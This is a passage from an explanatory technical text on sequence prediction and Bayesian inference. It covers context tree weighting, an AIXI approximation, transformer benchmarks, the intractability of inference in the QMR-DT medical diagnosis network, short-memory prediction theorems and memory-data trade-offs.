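Willems and colleagues prove a limit on the regret against any tree S with any probabilities at its leaves. If S has L leaves and the sequence has T symbols, with T at least L, the regret is at most

Γ(S) + L(½ log₂(T/L) + 1) + 2 bits.

Γ(S) is the number of coin tosses needed to grow S. It accounts for not knowing the shape of the tree, and it is the log(1/w) bound for a tree of prior weight w = 2^(−Γ(S)). The middle term accounts for having to learn the probabilities, and is about half the logarithm of the number of observations for each leaf. The final 2 bits come from turning probabilities into a codeword with a whole number of bits, so they do not apply to someone who only forecasts.

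For the three-leaf tree with D = 3 and a million symbols, learning the shape adds 5 bits of loss and learning the probabilities adds at most 30.5, so knowing the right tree in advance would help very little. A forecaster who always used the last three symbols would have to learn eight probabilities, with a limit of 76 bits. The bound holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. Its growth matches a lower bound that Jorma Rissanen proved in 1984, so no other method can do substantially better on this class.

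### Patterns that no short context captures

Rathmanner and Hutter list context tree weighting among the practical approximations to Solomonoff induction, but its hypothesis class is far narrower. A few lines of code can perfectly predict the sequence 1 0 1 00 1 000 1 0000…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last. With D = 10, the last ten symbols are all zeros both in the middle of a long run and at its end, so no tree in the class can predict when the next 1 will come. By the end of the run of 100 zeros, the KT estimator for that context gives a 1 a probability of about 0.02, for a loss of 5.5 bits, and the loss grows with later runs. Willems and colleagues mention a version without a depth limit, but it would not solve the problem, because each run of zeros is longer than any the forecaster has seen before.

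A single distant dependency is also hard to learn. Suppose each symbol repeats the one 20 places earlier with probability 0.9, and the first 20 are coin tosses. The 19 symbols in between carry no information about the next one, so with D = 19 the best possible forecast is one half. With D = 20 the class contains the right model, but a context tree must split on the 19 more recent symbols before it can split on the twentieth. It therefore needs 2²⁰ leaves, about a million, to express a rule with one unknown probability. The regret bound then guarantees an improvement over guessing only after about 6.6 million symbols, whereas a forecaster who knew which symbol to look at would need a few dozen. Exact averaging does not help, because the difficulty comes from how the class represents the pattern.

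### A world model for an agent

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness and colleagues, 2009) uses context tree weighting to build a working version of AIXI. This version replaces AIXI's mixture over all computable environments with a mixture over context trees, which predicts the agent's observations and rewards from its past actions and experience. The model encodes actions, observations and rewards as bits, and keeps one context tree for each bit of an observation or reward. To choose an action, the agent samples possible futures from this model and estimates which action leads to the most reward.

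The researchers tested the agent on small mazes, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and similar problems, without telling it the rules. In rock-paper-scissors, its opponent always played rock again after winning with rock and otherwise moved at random. A short context captures that habit, and the agent learned to exploit it. On eight problems it did at least as well as two competing learning agents, and with enough experience and search it came close to the best possible score. It needed 5,000 rounds of experience for the simplest maze and 5 million for the poker game.

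Updating the model took the same time per round however long the agent had been running. Planning took much more computation. In a game that required listening for a tiger before opening a door, the agent simulated 25,000 futures and took over ten seconds per decision. In a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states and only local vision, it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, which would require very large trees and an impractical amount of experience. Their results show that an exact mixture requiring little computation can support good decisions when recent history contains most of the relevant information.

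### Comparisons with trained networks

Because the exact Bayesian prediction can be computed, researchers can check how closely a neural network approaches it. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains*, Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from random context trees of depth up to five. They drew the trees from the algorithm's own prior, so no forecaster could have a lower expected loss than context tree weighting. One-layer networks did little better than counting overall symbol frequencies. Those with two or more layers followed the optimum fairly closely, and the gains levelled off at four. The researchers also designed by hand a transformer with D + 2 layers that could carry out the algorithm exactly for trees of depth up to D.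 In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with trees of depth up to 24, and their largest networks matched context tree weighting.

Neural networks can predict better than context tree weighting on data outside its model class. *The LZ78 Source* (2025) reports an experiment with a random process in which the relevant context keeps getting longer. After training on 100,000 sequences from this process, transformers with three to five layers had a lower loss than context tree weighting at every depth tested, though their loss was still far above that of the true probabilities. Context tree weighting had no training sequences, so the comparison reflects the transformers' training as well as their flexibility. On human DNA, which was new to both methods, the same transformers only matched context trees of depth three to five.

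A mixture that gives the KT estimator a prior weight of 0.10 can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. Training does not provide this guarantee. Zenil and colleagues compared 26 versions of language models with a KT code on streams of digits generated by simple programs. After 24 digits, the best version was 4.5 bits behind the KT code and the median was 36.5 bits behind.

Context tree weighting needs little computation because it treats contexts independently, but this can waste data, since observations in one context don't affect forecasts in another. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured the loss from this kind of independence in a process with 16 symbols. Each symbol stood for a hidden pair of values that evolved separately, so observations after one symbol were informative about others. After 1,024 symbols, a Bayesian predictor that learned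 a separate distribution for each preceding symbol had an expected extra loss of 0.124 bits per symbol compared with the true probabilities. A predictor that was given the pair structure, but not which pair each symbol stood for, reduced this to 0.038 bits by summing over all possible assignments of pairs to symbols. Transformers with eight layers reached 0.040 bits after learning the structure from examples.

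## Medical diagnosis networks: when Bayesian inference is intractable

Context tree weighting is fast because the contributions of different trees split into independent factors. In medical diagnosis, a similar shortcut works only for symptoms that the patient does not have. The standard example is QMR-DT, a probabilistic model of internal medicine that researchers at Stanford University developed around 1990. The model contains every hypothesis and probability that an ideal Bayesian predictor would need, but for many patients no one could compute the probabilities of their diseases.

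The medical knowledge in QMR-DT comes from Quick Medical Reference, a University of Pittsburgh program that helps doctors with difficult diagnoses and ranks diseases by hand-made scores. Its knowledge base took over 25 person-years to build, according to *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (2013). *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (Shwe and Cooper, 2013; first published in 1991) describes QMR-DT, the probabilistic version, which has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings (such as symptoms and test results) and 40,740 links between them. The prior probabilities of the diseases come from the records of about 192,000 hospital patients.

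### Bayesian networks and the noisy-OR rule

A *Bayesian network* consists of variables and arrows between them, arranged so that no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend only on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of values. In QMR-DT, every arrow runs from a disease to a finding. Diseases are independent of one another before any findings are known, and a patient can have several at once.

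The average finding has ten possible causes, and a full table for ten yes-or-no parents would need 1,024 probabilities. The *noisy-OR* rule needs only ten. It assumes that each disease the patient has may cause the finding, with its own probability q, independently of the others. The finding is absent only if every one of them fails to cause it:

P(finding absent) = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…, with one factor for each disease present.

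Suppose disease A has a prior probability of 0.1 and causes a cough with probability 0.8, while disease B has a prior probability of 0.2 and causes a cough with probability 0.5. Nothing else causes coughs. For a patient with a cough there are three possibilities:

| Diseases present | Prior × probability of a cough | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 | 0.372 |
| B only | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.090 | 0.523 |
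| A and B | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018 | 0.105 |

The cough therefore raises the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.477 and that of B from 0.2 to 0.628. It also makes the two diseases dependent. If a test then confirms B, the probability of A falls to 0.167, because B already accounts for the cough. If the test rules B out, A is certain. By contrast, if the patient has no cough, the probability of A falls to 0.022 whether or not the patient has B.

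### Why positive findings are expensive

The table lists every combination of diseases that could explain the cough, and 534 diseases allow 2⁵³⁴ combinations. Shwe and Cooper estimated that a machine doing 100 billion multiplications per second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to work through them.

For absent findings, the distributive law turns this sum into a product with one factor per disease. In the example, the probability of no cough is (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.828. A finding that is present has a probability of one minus such a product, and several of these do not combine into a single product. Heckerman (2013), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, a paper from 1989, gets round this by rewriting present findings in terms of absent ones. For two findings,

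P(both present) = 1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent).

If A also causes fever with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.8, the probability of cough and fever together is 1 − 0.828 − 0.798 + 0.7462 = 0.1202. Each term is easy to compute, but there is one for every subset of the present findings, so Heckerman's algorithm, Quickscore, needs 2^m terms for m present findings. An absent finding only adds a factor to each existing term.

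Quickscore typically took less than a minute to process nine present findings on a Macintosh II. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) used a late-1990s workstation to try 48 much harder cases from clinicopathological conferences, where doctors discuss difficult diagnoses. The median case had 36 present findings and the largest had 61. Quickscore could handle about 20, enough for only four of the cases, and Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that it would need 50 years per case on average.

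Doubling a computer's speed lets Quickscore handle only one more present finding in the same time. At a trillion multiplications per second, the products for the median case would take about 40 seconds and those for the largest case about 40 years. Quickscore also loses precision, because it adds and subtracts a huge number of terms to arrive at a very small probability. Jaakkola and Jordan began to have numerical trouble with 16 present findings.

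### Sampling

Instead of adding up all the combinations of diseases, a program can look at a random selection. *Likelihood weighting*, the method that Shwe and Cooper used, has three steps:

1. Draw a combination of diseases at random.
2. Weight it by the probability it gives to the patient's findings, with a correction if the draw did not follow the prior probabilities.
3. Estimate the probability of each disease as the share of the total weight that comes from combinations containing it.

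Draws from the prior rarely include the right diseases. In one case, the observed findings had a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰ in a patient with no disease, while the best disease combinations the sampler found had joint probabilities with the findings of about 10⁻⁴⁴. Shwe and Cooper therefore made the sampler favour diseases that looked probable from earlier draws. They also counted each draw partly for and partly against every disease, according to the disease's probability given the rest of the draw.

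They tested the method on two patients, each with about 50 present findings. After 16 hours, the estimates for the 20 most probable diseases had correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 with those from a 64-hour run. Without the adjustment from earlier draws, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.54. The 64-hour run used the same algorithm, so the high correlations mainly show that the algorithm's results were consistent.

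One of these patients had secondary pulmonary hypertension, but the long run gave that disease a probability of 0.00066 and primary pulmonary hypertension 0.99. More computation would not have corrected this error, which Shwe and Cooper blamed largely on the model. The model has no links between diseases, so it could not represent the patient's heart-valve disease as a cause of the hypertension.

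Jaakkola and Jordan later ran the sampler twice on all 48 cases, with 400,000 draws each time. They checked the estimates against upper and lower bounds on the probability of each patient's findings, which they had computed by another method. Both runs gave estimates approximately within the bounds in only 24 cases, and across the full set the two runs often gave different results for the diseases.

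### Variational approximation

Those bounds came from a *variational* method, which replaces a difficult expression with a simpler one and adjusts the simpler one to fit as closely as possible. If u is the probability that a finding is absent given the patient's diseases, the finding is present with probability 1 − u. For any positive u, this is at most 1/(4u), because (2u − 1)² is never negative. With noisy-OR, u is a product over the diseases present, so 1/(4u) is a product too, and using it in place of 1 − u means a present finding takes no more computation to process than an absent one. For the cough, the bound starts at 1/4 and is multiplied by 5 if the patient has A and by 2 if the patient has B.

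The replacement can be inaccurate. In the two-disease example, it gives A a probability of 0.36 and B 0.33, compared with exact values of 0.48 and 0.63. Jaakkola and Jordan choose the best-fitting bound for each finding from a family of such bounds. They also keep the exact formula for the findings where the replacement would cause the most error. With 12 exact findings, Quickscore handles only 4,096 products, however many other findings there are.

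They measured accuracy by how far down the approximate ranking a doctor would have to read to find the 20 diseases that are really the most probable:

| Cases | Method | Average time | Diseases to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that Quickscore could solve | Exact | 26.9 seconds | 20 |
| Same four | Variational, 8 findings exact | 0.11 seconds | 23 |
| Same four | The 8 exact findings alone | About 0.1 seconds | More than 50 |
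| 24 selected from all 48 | Variational, 12 findings exact | 0.29 seconds | 30 |
| Same 24 | Sampling | 8.83 seconds | 70 |

The variational method was clearly better for the same computing time, but the comparison in the last two rows has a weakness. No exact answers existed for most of these cases, so Jaakkola and Jordan used long sampling runs as the standard and kept only the 24 cases in which the runs agreed with the variational bounds. This leaves out the patients for whom the approximations may have been worst. The variational method can also give guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each disease's probability. Over all 48 cases, these bounds were tight for about a third of the diseases and uninformative for nearly half.

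### Why no general method is likely to exist

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*. This means that an algorithm that could always do it in polynomial time would also yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the proof works because a network can encode a satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions:

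1. Represent each logical variable by a fair coin toss.
2. Add a node for each condition that is true exactly when the tosses satisfy it.
3. Join these nodes to a final one, through intermediate nodes if necessary, so that it is true only if all the conditions hold.

The probability that the final node is true is the fraction of assignments that satisfy every condition. For the conditions "x or y" and "not x, or y", two of the four assignments work, so the probability is 1/2. Adding the condition "not y" reduces it to zero. Computing the probability therefore shows whether any assignment satisfies every condition.

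Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation with a guaranteed error is NP-hard as well. An algorithm that guaranteed an answer within some constant factor would distinguish zero from a positive probability, which is all that the satisfiability problem requires. Guaranteeing an absolute error below 0.5 is also hard, although always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5. If an algorithm could do better, we could tell it that all the conditions hold and ask for the probability that the first variable is true. If the answer is at least 0.5, the real probability is above zero, so any satisfiable list of conditions has a solution with that variable true. If the answer is lower, it has one with the variable false. We could fix the variable to that value, repeat the process for the others, and then check whether the complete assignment satisfies the conditions. If it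 doesn't, they have no solution. Huggins reports that random sampling doesn't avoid the difficulty, because under a similar assumption about NP, no polynomial-time randomised algorithm could achieve either kind of guarantee with high probability.

These theorems concern algorithms that must succeed on every network and every set of observations. They do not imply that a particular patient's diagnosis is hard to compute, or that approximations will usually be poor. In practice, approximate inference can be easier than exact inference. Jaakkola and Jordan compare this to fluid mechanics, where exact solutions are often infeasible but numerical approximations work well. Showing that typical cases are hard requires other assumptions, such as the cryptographic ones used in a later case.

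### Conditions that make inference feasible

Inference is much easier when a network's connections are sparse enough, as measured by its *treewidth*. To find the treewidth, we connect every pair of parents that share a child, ignoring the directions of the arrows. We then add connections until every loop of more than three variables has a shortcut, choosing them to keep the largest fully connected group as small as possible. The treewidth is the size of that group minus one. A simple chain of variables has treewidth 1. Standard exact algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the size of the network, so a chain of thousands of yes-or-no variables is easy. For the 48 hospital cases, the median size of the largest group was 151.5 variables, and a table for that many yes-or-no variables would need about 4 × 10⁴⁵ entries.

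In 2010, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that low treewidth is also necessary for efficient inference, in a qualified sense. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, meaning that a standard form of the satisfiability problem takes exponential time, then no algorithm can solve arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time. But an algorithm for a narrower class of networks can still exploit other structure. Quickscore does so when a patient has few present findings, using the noisy-OR formula as well as the pattern of arrows.

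The other condition for Dagum and Luby's hardness result is that networks may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, as they point out in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997). The satisfiability network needs such extremes because its conditions are either certainly true or certainly false. Huggins explains that Dagum and Luby also found a polynomial-time randomised algorithm for networks without such extremes. The algorithm requires a limit on the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that a variable's parents can give any one of its values. Keeping all probabilities well away from 0 and 1 ensures this.

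QMR-DT does not fit this condition well. If ten diseases can each cause a finding with probability 0.8, the probability that the finding is absent is nearly 1 when the patient has none of them and about one in ten million when the patient has all ten. Moderate probabilities also help with some questions more than others. *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, by Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, shows that finding the single most probable combination of values remains NP-hard, even approximately. In the cough example, that combination is B without A.

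### Does approximation solve the problem?

Many psychologists describe perception, language and reasoning as Bayesian inference. When critics object that the calculations are intractable, a common answer is that the mind only approximates them. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued that this answer is not enough. Their example is again the most probable combination, which is NP-hard to find. Finding one that is nearly as probable is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, however low. They argue that when an approximation algorithm performs well in experiments, it is because the problem is tractable for the inputs used. An explanation of fast human inference therefore has to identify the inputs that make the problem tractable. For some of these, such as networks with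 low treewidth, exact inference is fast too.

Kwisthout and van Rooij conclude in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* that approximation is "neither panacea nor placebo", and they give an example in which it helps, but only on restricted inputs. An observer wants the explanation that is best under most settings of some unknown background variables. The observer draws settings at random, finds the best explanation for each, and takes a majority vote. If one of two explanations is best under 90 per cent of the settings, five draws identify it with 99 per cent probability. If it is best under only 51 per cent, the same reliability requires about 13,500 draws, and in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of background variables. Each draw also requires an exact calculation, which is feasible only if the treewidth is low and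 the variables have few possible values.

Researchers who model the mind as a sampler can reply that nobody needs a guarantee for every input. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) treats inference as a form of sampling and judges a mental process by how well it serves the agent's goals. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013) had earlier made a similar argument about medical decisions, that a delay can do so much harm that a rough method has a higher expected value than a complete analysis. *Rational representations of uncertainty* (Davis) describes an account on which an agent should keep computing only while the gain in accuracy justifies the extra computation. A later case covers the evidence that people draw samples.

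Advocates of sampling are right that an agent can do well without guarantees, but whether it does depends on which problems it meets, and Kwisthout and colleagues want modellers to specify these. The 48 hospital cases support this request, because the sampler gave consistent results for some patients and not for others, even though the network, the algorithm and the number of draws stayed the same. However, Kwisthout and van Rooij also ask for a formal proof that the restricted problem is tractable, and no such proof identifies the patients for whom the variational method worked. Requiring a proof is reasonable for a theory of how minds cope in general, but too strict as a test of whether a method is worth using.

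Davis accepts that inference sometimes remains intractable even with approximation, and adds that a feasible approximation may still not be the best use of limited resources. An agent can also represent the problem differently. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* describes a program that does this by building a small network for each patient, containing only disorders that explain at least one abnormal finding. The program starts with broad families of disorders and splits the most probable ones into subtypes.

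Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, asks what it means to say that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with three possible interpretations. For forecasts, KL error is at least one clear measure of how close an approximation is. But calculating it requires the exact probabilities, which could not be computed for 44 of the 48 hospital cases.

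## Predicting from a short memory

Even when we cannot calculate the KL error of an approximate forecast, we can sometimes prove in advance that it is small. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves this for forecasters who remember only the last L symbols of a sequence. The bound on their error depends on how much information the past and the future share, not on how far back the relevant events lie.

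### What forgetting costs

The shared information I is how much knowing the whole past reduces the expected log loss, in bits, of predicting the whole future. For tosses of a coin with a known bias, I is zero. For a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 and starts with either with equal probability, I is one bit, because the past only shows which of the two possible sequences is occurring.

Sharan and colleagues compare two forecasters who both know the environment's true probabilities. One remembers the whole history and the other only a window of the last L symbols. The window forecaster's average KL error, measured against the full-history forecaster, is at most I/L bits per symbol:

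1. Cut the sequence into blocks of L symbols, and imagine a third forecaster who forgets everything at the start of each block but remembers what has happened since.
2. Over one block, this forgetful forecaster's expected extra loss is the information that the forgotten past carries about the block. That is at most I bits.
3. The window always covers at least what the forgetful forecaster remembers, so the window forecaster's expected loss is no higher.
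4. The window forecaster therefore loses at most I extra bits per L symbols.

The limit holds because whenever the forgetful forecaster's probabilities differ from the correct ones, the next symbol is evidence about what happened before the block, and later forecasts can use it. There are only I bits to discover, so large errors cannot go on for long.

A *hidden Markov model* moves at random among a finite number of unseen states, which emit the observed symbols. The past affects the future only through the current state, so I is at most log₂ n bits when there are n states. The forgetful forecaster is a mixture over the states in which the block might begin. If the n states are equally likely, each has weight w = 1/n, so the log(1/w) bound limits the forecaster's regret to the same log₂ n bits.

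With 1,024 states, I is at most 10 bits, so a window of 100 symbols guarantees an average error of at most 0.1 bits. For binary symbols, the forecast probability of a one then differs from the correct probability by at most 0.19 on average. Halving the 0.19 bound requires a window four times as long.

Sharan and colleagues give the example of a model that repeats one binary string forever. If the string consists of 1,024 random bits, each symbol is a copy of the one 1,024 places earlier, but a predictor doesn't need to remember that far back. The last 20 symbols are enough to identify the current place in the string about 99.9 per cent of the time.

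Other processes need nearly the whole window that the theorem prescribes. Suppose again that each symbol repeats the one 20 places earlier with probability 0.9, the pattern that context tree weighting was slow to learn. Each of the last 20 symbols carries 0.53 bits about a future symbol, so I is 10.6 bits. For a window of 19 symbols, the theorem bounds the error at 0.56 bits, and the actual error is 0.53 bits. Sharan and colleagues prove that for any small error ε, some hidden Markov model requires a window of at least a constant times (log n)/ε. Their model moves around a ring of states, each of which emits its more likely symbol only slightly more than half the time, so the symbols in a short window could have come from many parts of the ring.

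The amount of memory that a perfect forecaster needs can far exceed I. Sharan and colleagues cite a result that, for some pairs of past and future, any summary that preserves everything relevant in the past must be exponentially longer than I. The theorem avoids this problem because it allows a small average error.

### The data needed to learn a window model

The window forecaster in the theorem already knows how often each symbol follows each window. A forecaster that has to learn these frequencies from data faces 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different windows of 100 binary symbols. Observing that many symbols at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. The hidden Markov model has only about a million parameters, nearly all of them probabilities of moving from one state to another. With unlimited computing time, a forecaster could learn to predict its output from a number of observations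 roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

Sharan and colleagues also prove that simple counting over windows works on a single sequence from a hidden Markov model, provided the sequence is exponentially long in L. The result covers only errors above 1/(log n)^(1/4), which is more than half a bit for 1,024 states, so it does not apply to the example.

Sharan and colleagues argue that, if certain other problems are as hard as they seem, no algorithm for hidden Markov models in general both needs little data and runs fast. For small alphabets they use *parity with noise*, which is parity learning with occasional wrong answers. Suppose a process emits 40 random bits and then a 41st, the parity of a fixed, secret subset of them. The process flips this last bit with probability 0.01, then starts again with 40 new bits and the same subset. By their construction, a hidden Markov model with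 163 states can generate such data, because it only has to track its position and whether the number of ones in the subset so far is odd or even.

Forecasting the 41st bit requires finding the right subset of the 40 positions among about a trillion possibilities. Solving linear equations would find it if there were no noise, but with noise, a few wrong equations make the solution wrong. A computer can still try every subset, though each additional position doubles the work. The fastest algorithm known to Sharan and colleagues needed about 2^(k/log k) steps and observations for k positions.

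For large alphabets, the argument depends on a conjecture about random constraint problems. An algorithm receives a long list of constraints on N yes-or-no variables and has to decide whether they are purely random or most were chosen to fit a hidden solution. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues conjectured that every polynomial-time algorithm needs about N^(r/2) constraints, where r depends on the type of constraint. With 1,000 variables and r = 10, that is 10¹⁵ constraints, although far fewer contain enough information to decide. If the conjecture holds, efficient learners of some hidden Markov models need as much data as counting over windows, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

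Feldman and colleagues proved their conjecture for algorithms that use only statistical averages of the data, and others proved it for a powerful family of optimisation methods. These results are considerable evidence for the conjecture, but they don't cover every algorithm. For example, parity without noise is easy to learn by solving linear equations, a method that uses more than statistical averages. A fast algorithm for either hard problem would remove the corresponding limit on learning, but the limit on window length doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

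The hard examples are also unusually fragile, because changing one bit in the secret subset reverses the parity. Sharan and colleagues suggest that processes that remain predictable when noise corrupts some observations may need much less data, but they don't prove this.

### A good average can hide important failures

In the parity process, a forecaster who gives every symbol a probability of one half loses only 0.022 bits more per symbol than the best possible forecaster. This average gap is small even though the forecaster misses the only predictable symbol in every 41. Sharan and colleagues had to add more parity bits after the random ones to make the failure show up in the average.

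The same can happen with the window of 100 symbols. Its average error of 0.1 bits might consist of small errors throughout, or of a whole bit lost on every tenth symbol. If those symbols are the ones that matter, the guarantee is of little use. Sharan and colleagues give the example of text, where guessing common words such as "the" greatly improves a forecaster's average score, but no short passage contains the main message of a story. They mention the short film *Sunspring*, whose script came from a neural network. Most of the script's sentences make sense individually, but the film has no overall plot.

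They therefore describe their theorem as partly a negative result about average error. They suggest testing forecasters only at selected moments, for instance with questions about a text, or giving more weight to uncommon symbols. They consider average error a sensible measure for a financial forecaster who makes many similar bets, which is reasonable if no single bet can be ruinous.

### Better uses of a small memory

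Storing the latest symbols exactly as they arrived is often a poor use of memory. The two coins from the first section, which land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, are an example. Remembering the last ten tosses requires 1,024 memory states. A forecaster who does this and guesses that the coin is biased after seven or more heads is wrong 17 per cent of the time if the coin is fair and 12 per cent if it is biased. Hellman and Cover's counter can get close to an error rate of one in 513 with ten states. This is compatible with the window theorem. The identity of the coin is worth at most one bit, so the theorem guarantees only that a window of ten has an average error of at most 0.1 bits per toss.

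Berg and colleagues explain where Hellman and Cover's formula for the lowest error, 1/(1 + √(γ^(S−1))), comes from. For each of the S states, they divide the share of time the machine spends there with the biased coin by the share with the fair coin, and they order the states by this ratio. The ratio can grow by a factor of at most γ from one state to the next, so the highest ratio is at most γ^(S−1) times the lowest. If the machine is wrong with probability e for either coin, some state must have a ratio of at least (1 − e)/e and another a ratio of at most e/(1 − e). Hence ((1 − e)/e)² is at most γ^(S−1), which gives the formula.

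Counting heads, the obvious method, performs much worse. A machine that compares the number of heads with the number of tosses has to count both, which takes about k² states for k tosses, so its error falls exponentially only in the square root of S. Efficient machines rely on rare events that strongly favour one coin, such as a long run of heads.

Hellman and Cover's counter also needs random numbers from outside to make exits from its end states rare. A machine without them can make exits rare only by waiting for an unusual run of tosses, and it uses up states keeping track of the run. Hellman and Cover proved that, for any number of states, there are problems on which every deterministic machine with that many states is wrong almost half the time, while a randomised machine is almost never wrong.

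If two of these counters start at opposite ends and receive the same tosses, their predictions can differ for a long time. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe how the economist Andrea Wilson used a similar model to explain belief polarisation, in which people with different initial views draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In Wilson's model this happens even though the agents use their few memory states as well as possible.

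### Trading memory for data

The first section covered Raz's theorem that a learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many observations to learn a hidden n-bit string from parities. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, unlike the limits based on parity with noise, and it holds even for learners with unlimited computing time.

The proof in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* begins with learners whose memory holds only linear equations about the hidden string. To move towards any particular memory state with enough equations to narrow down the string substantially, a learner needs a new observation that happens to fit that state's equations, which has an exponentially small probability. The number of such steps needed to reach the state is proportional to n, so the probability of reaching it is about 2^(−cn²) for some constant c. A learner with too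 little memory has too few of these states to have a substantial chance of reaching any of them. In the harder part of the proof, Raz shows that these restricted learners can imitate any other learner without using too much additional memory.

The exact threshold is unknown, but Raz notes that a careful version of solving linear equations needs only about n²/4 bits. For a 1,000-bit string, the threshold is therefore between 40,000 and 250,000 bits.

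The theorem depends on the learner being unable to return to an observation it has not stored. When an algorithm can reread its input at will, the known trade-offs between memory and time are much weaker. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) covers an intermediate case, in which learners go through the same data twice. With memory well below n^1.5 bits, they still need a number of observations exponential in √n. Others have extended Raz's method to many other tasks, including learning decision trees and low-degree polynomials.

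Raz also turned the theorem into an encryption scheme. Two people who share a secret string can use its parities with publicly known random strings to encrypt messages one bit at a time. They can predict each parity exactly because they know the secret string, but an eavesdropper with less than n²/25 bits of memory can do almost no better than guess the next one, even after seeing a huge number of earlier ones.

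### Measuring artificial and living predictors

The physicist Sarah Marzen and several co-authors have compared networks, living neurons and people with the best possible predictor. In *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning Reveal When Next-Generation Reservoir Computer Predictions Succeed*, Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2023) generated binary sequences from large random hidden Markov models in which the current state and the emitted symbol together determine the next state. Once a forecaster has identified the state, it can track every later state and always guess the more likely symbol. The researchers drew each state's probability of emitting a one uniformly between 0 and 1, so the less likely symbol has an average probability of 1/4, and the best forecaster is wrong about a quarter of the time.

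Marzen and colleagues trained several kinds of recurrent network, which update an internal summary after every symbol, on 100 such models with about 240 states each. All of them typically made at least 50 per cent more errors than an optimal predictor, or about 37 wrong guesses in 100 instead of 25. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which learn what to keep in their summary, were the most accurate. Another design used only the last ten symbols, and the researchers calculated that processing those symbols better could not have helped it much.

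These results are consistent with the window theorem. With 240 states, I can be as high as 7.9 bits, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.79 bits for a window of ten. But ignoring the past gives an error of only about 0.28 bits per symbol here, and the theorem's bound falls below that only for windows longer than 28 symbols.

Short windows do even worse when the past and the future share an infinite amount of information. Marzen and colleagues consider one such process, in which a window of m symbols has an extra loss of about 1/m natural units. They estimate that a window needs more than 1,000 symbols to come within 10 per cent of the lowest possible error rate. The I/L bound guarantees nothing in this case, although the error still falls as the window grows.

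*Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited* (2019) found that LSTMs and two other methods missed the highest possible accuracy by as much as 50 per cent, even on simple processes. A limited window does not explain the LSTMs' shortfall. Methods that inferred the hidden states directly reached the highest possible accuracy with orders of magnitude less data, but these methods had the advantage of assuming the right kind of model, and the networks were small. Larger networks can learn to track hidden states, as a later case shows.

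We can also measure a predictor's accuracy relative to how much it remembers. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) develops a way to calculate the best accuracy any predictor could achieve with a given number of bits about the past. In a 2023 talk, *Resource-rational prediction in real and artificial neural networks*, Marzen concluded that neurons in a dish and people predict as well as their limited memory allows, and that LSTMs do so when data are scarce.

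The published measurements for neurons are less impressive. In *Prediction in cultured cortical neural networks*, Lamberti, Tripathi and colleagues (2023) grew networks of rat neurons on electrodes and stimulated them at irregular intervals for 20 hours. They measured memory by how much the neurons' activity revealed about the time since the last stimulus, and prediction by how much it revealed about the time until the next one. Cultures that received electrical pulses at a single point achieved 67 per cent of the best prediction possible given what they remembered, while those that received flashes of light all over achieved 30 per cent.

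Most of this predictive information came from the neurons' immediate response to a stimulus. Stimuli were always at least a second apart, so any sign that one had just occurred was also evidence that another would not follow immediately, and a culture could score above zero without having learned anything. With electrical pulses, however, prediction depended less on this immediate response over the 20 hours, while the connections between the neurons changed. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes a follow-up in which NMDA receptors, which are involved in changing connections, were crucial for stabilising these memory traces and improving prediction.

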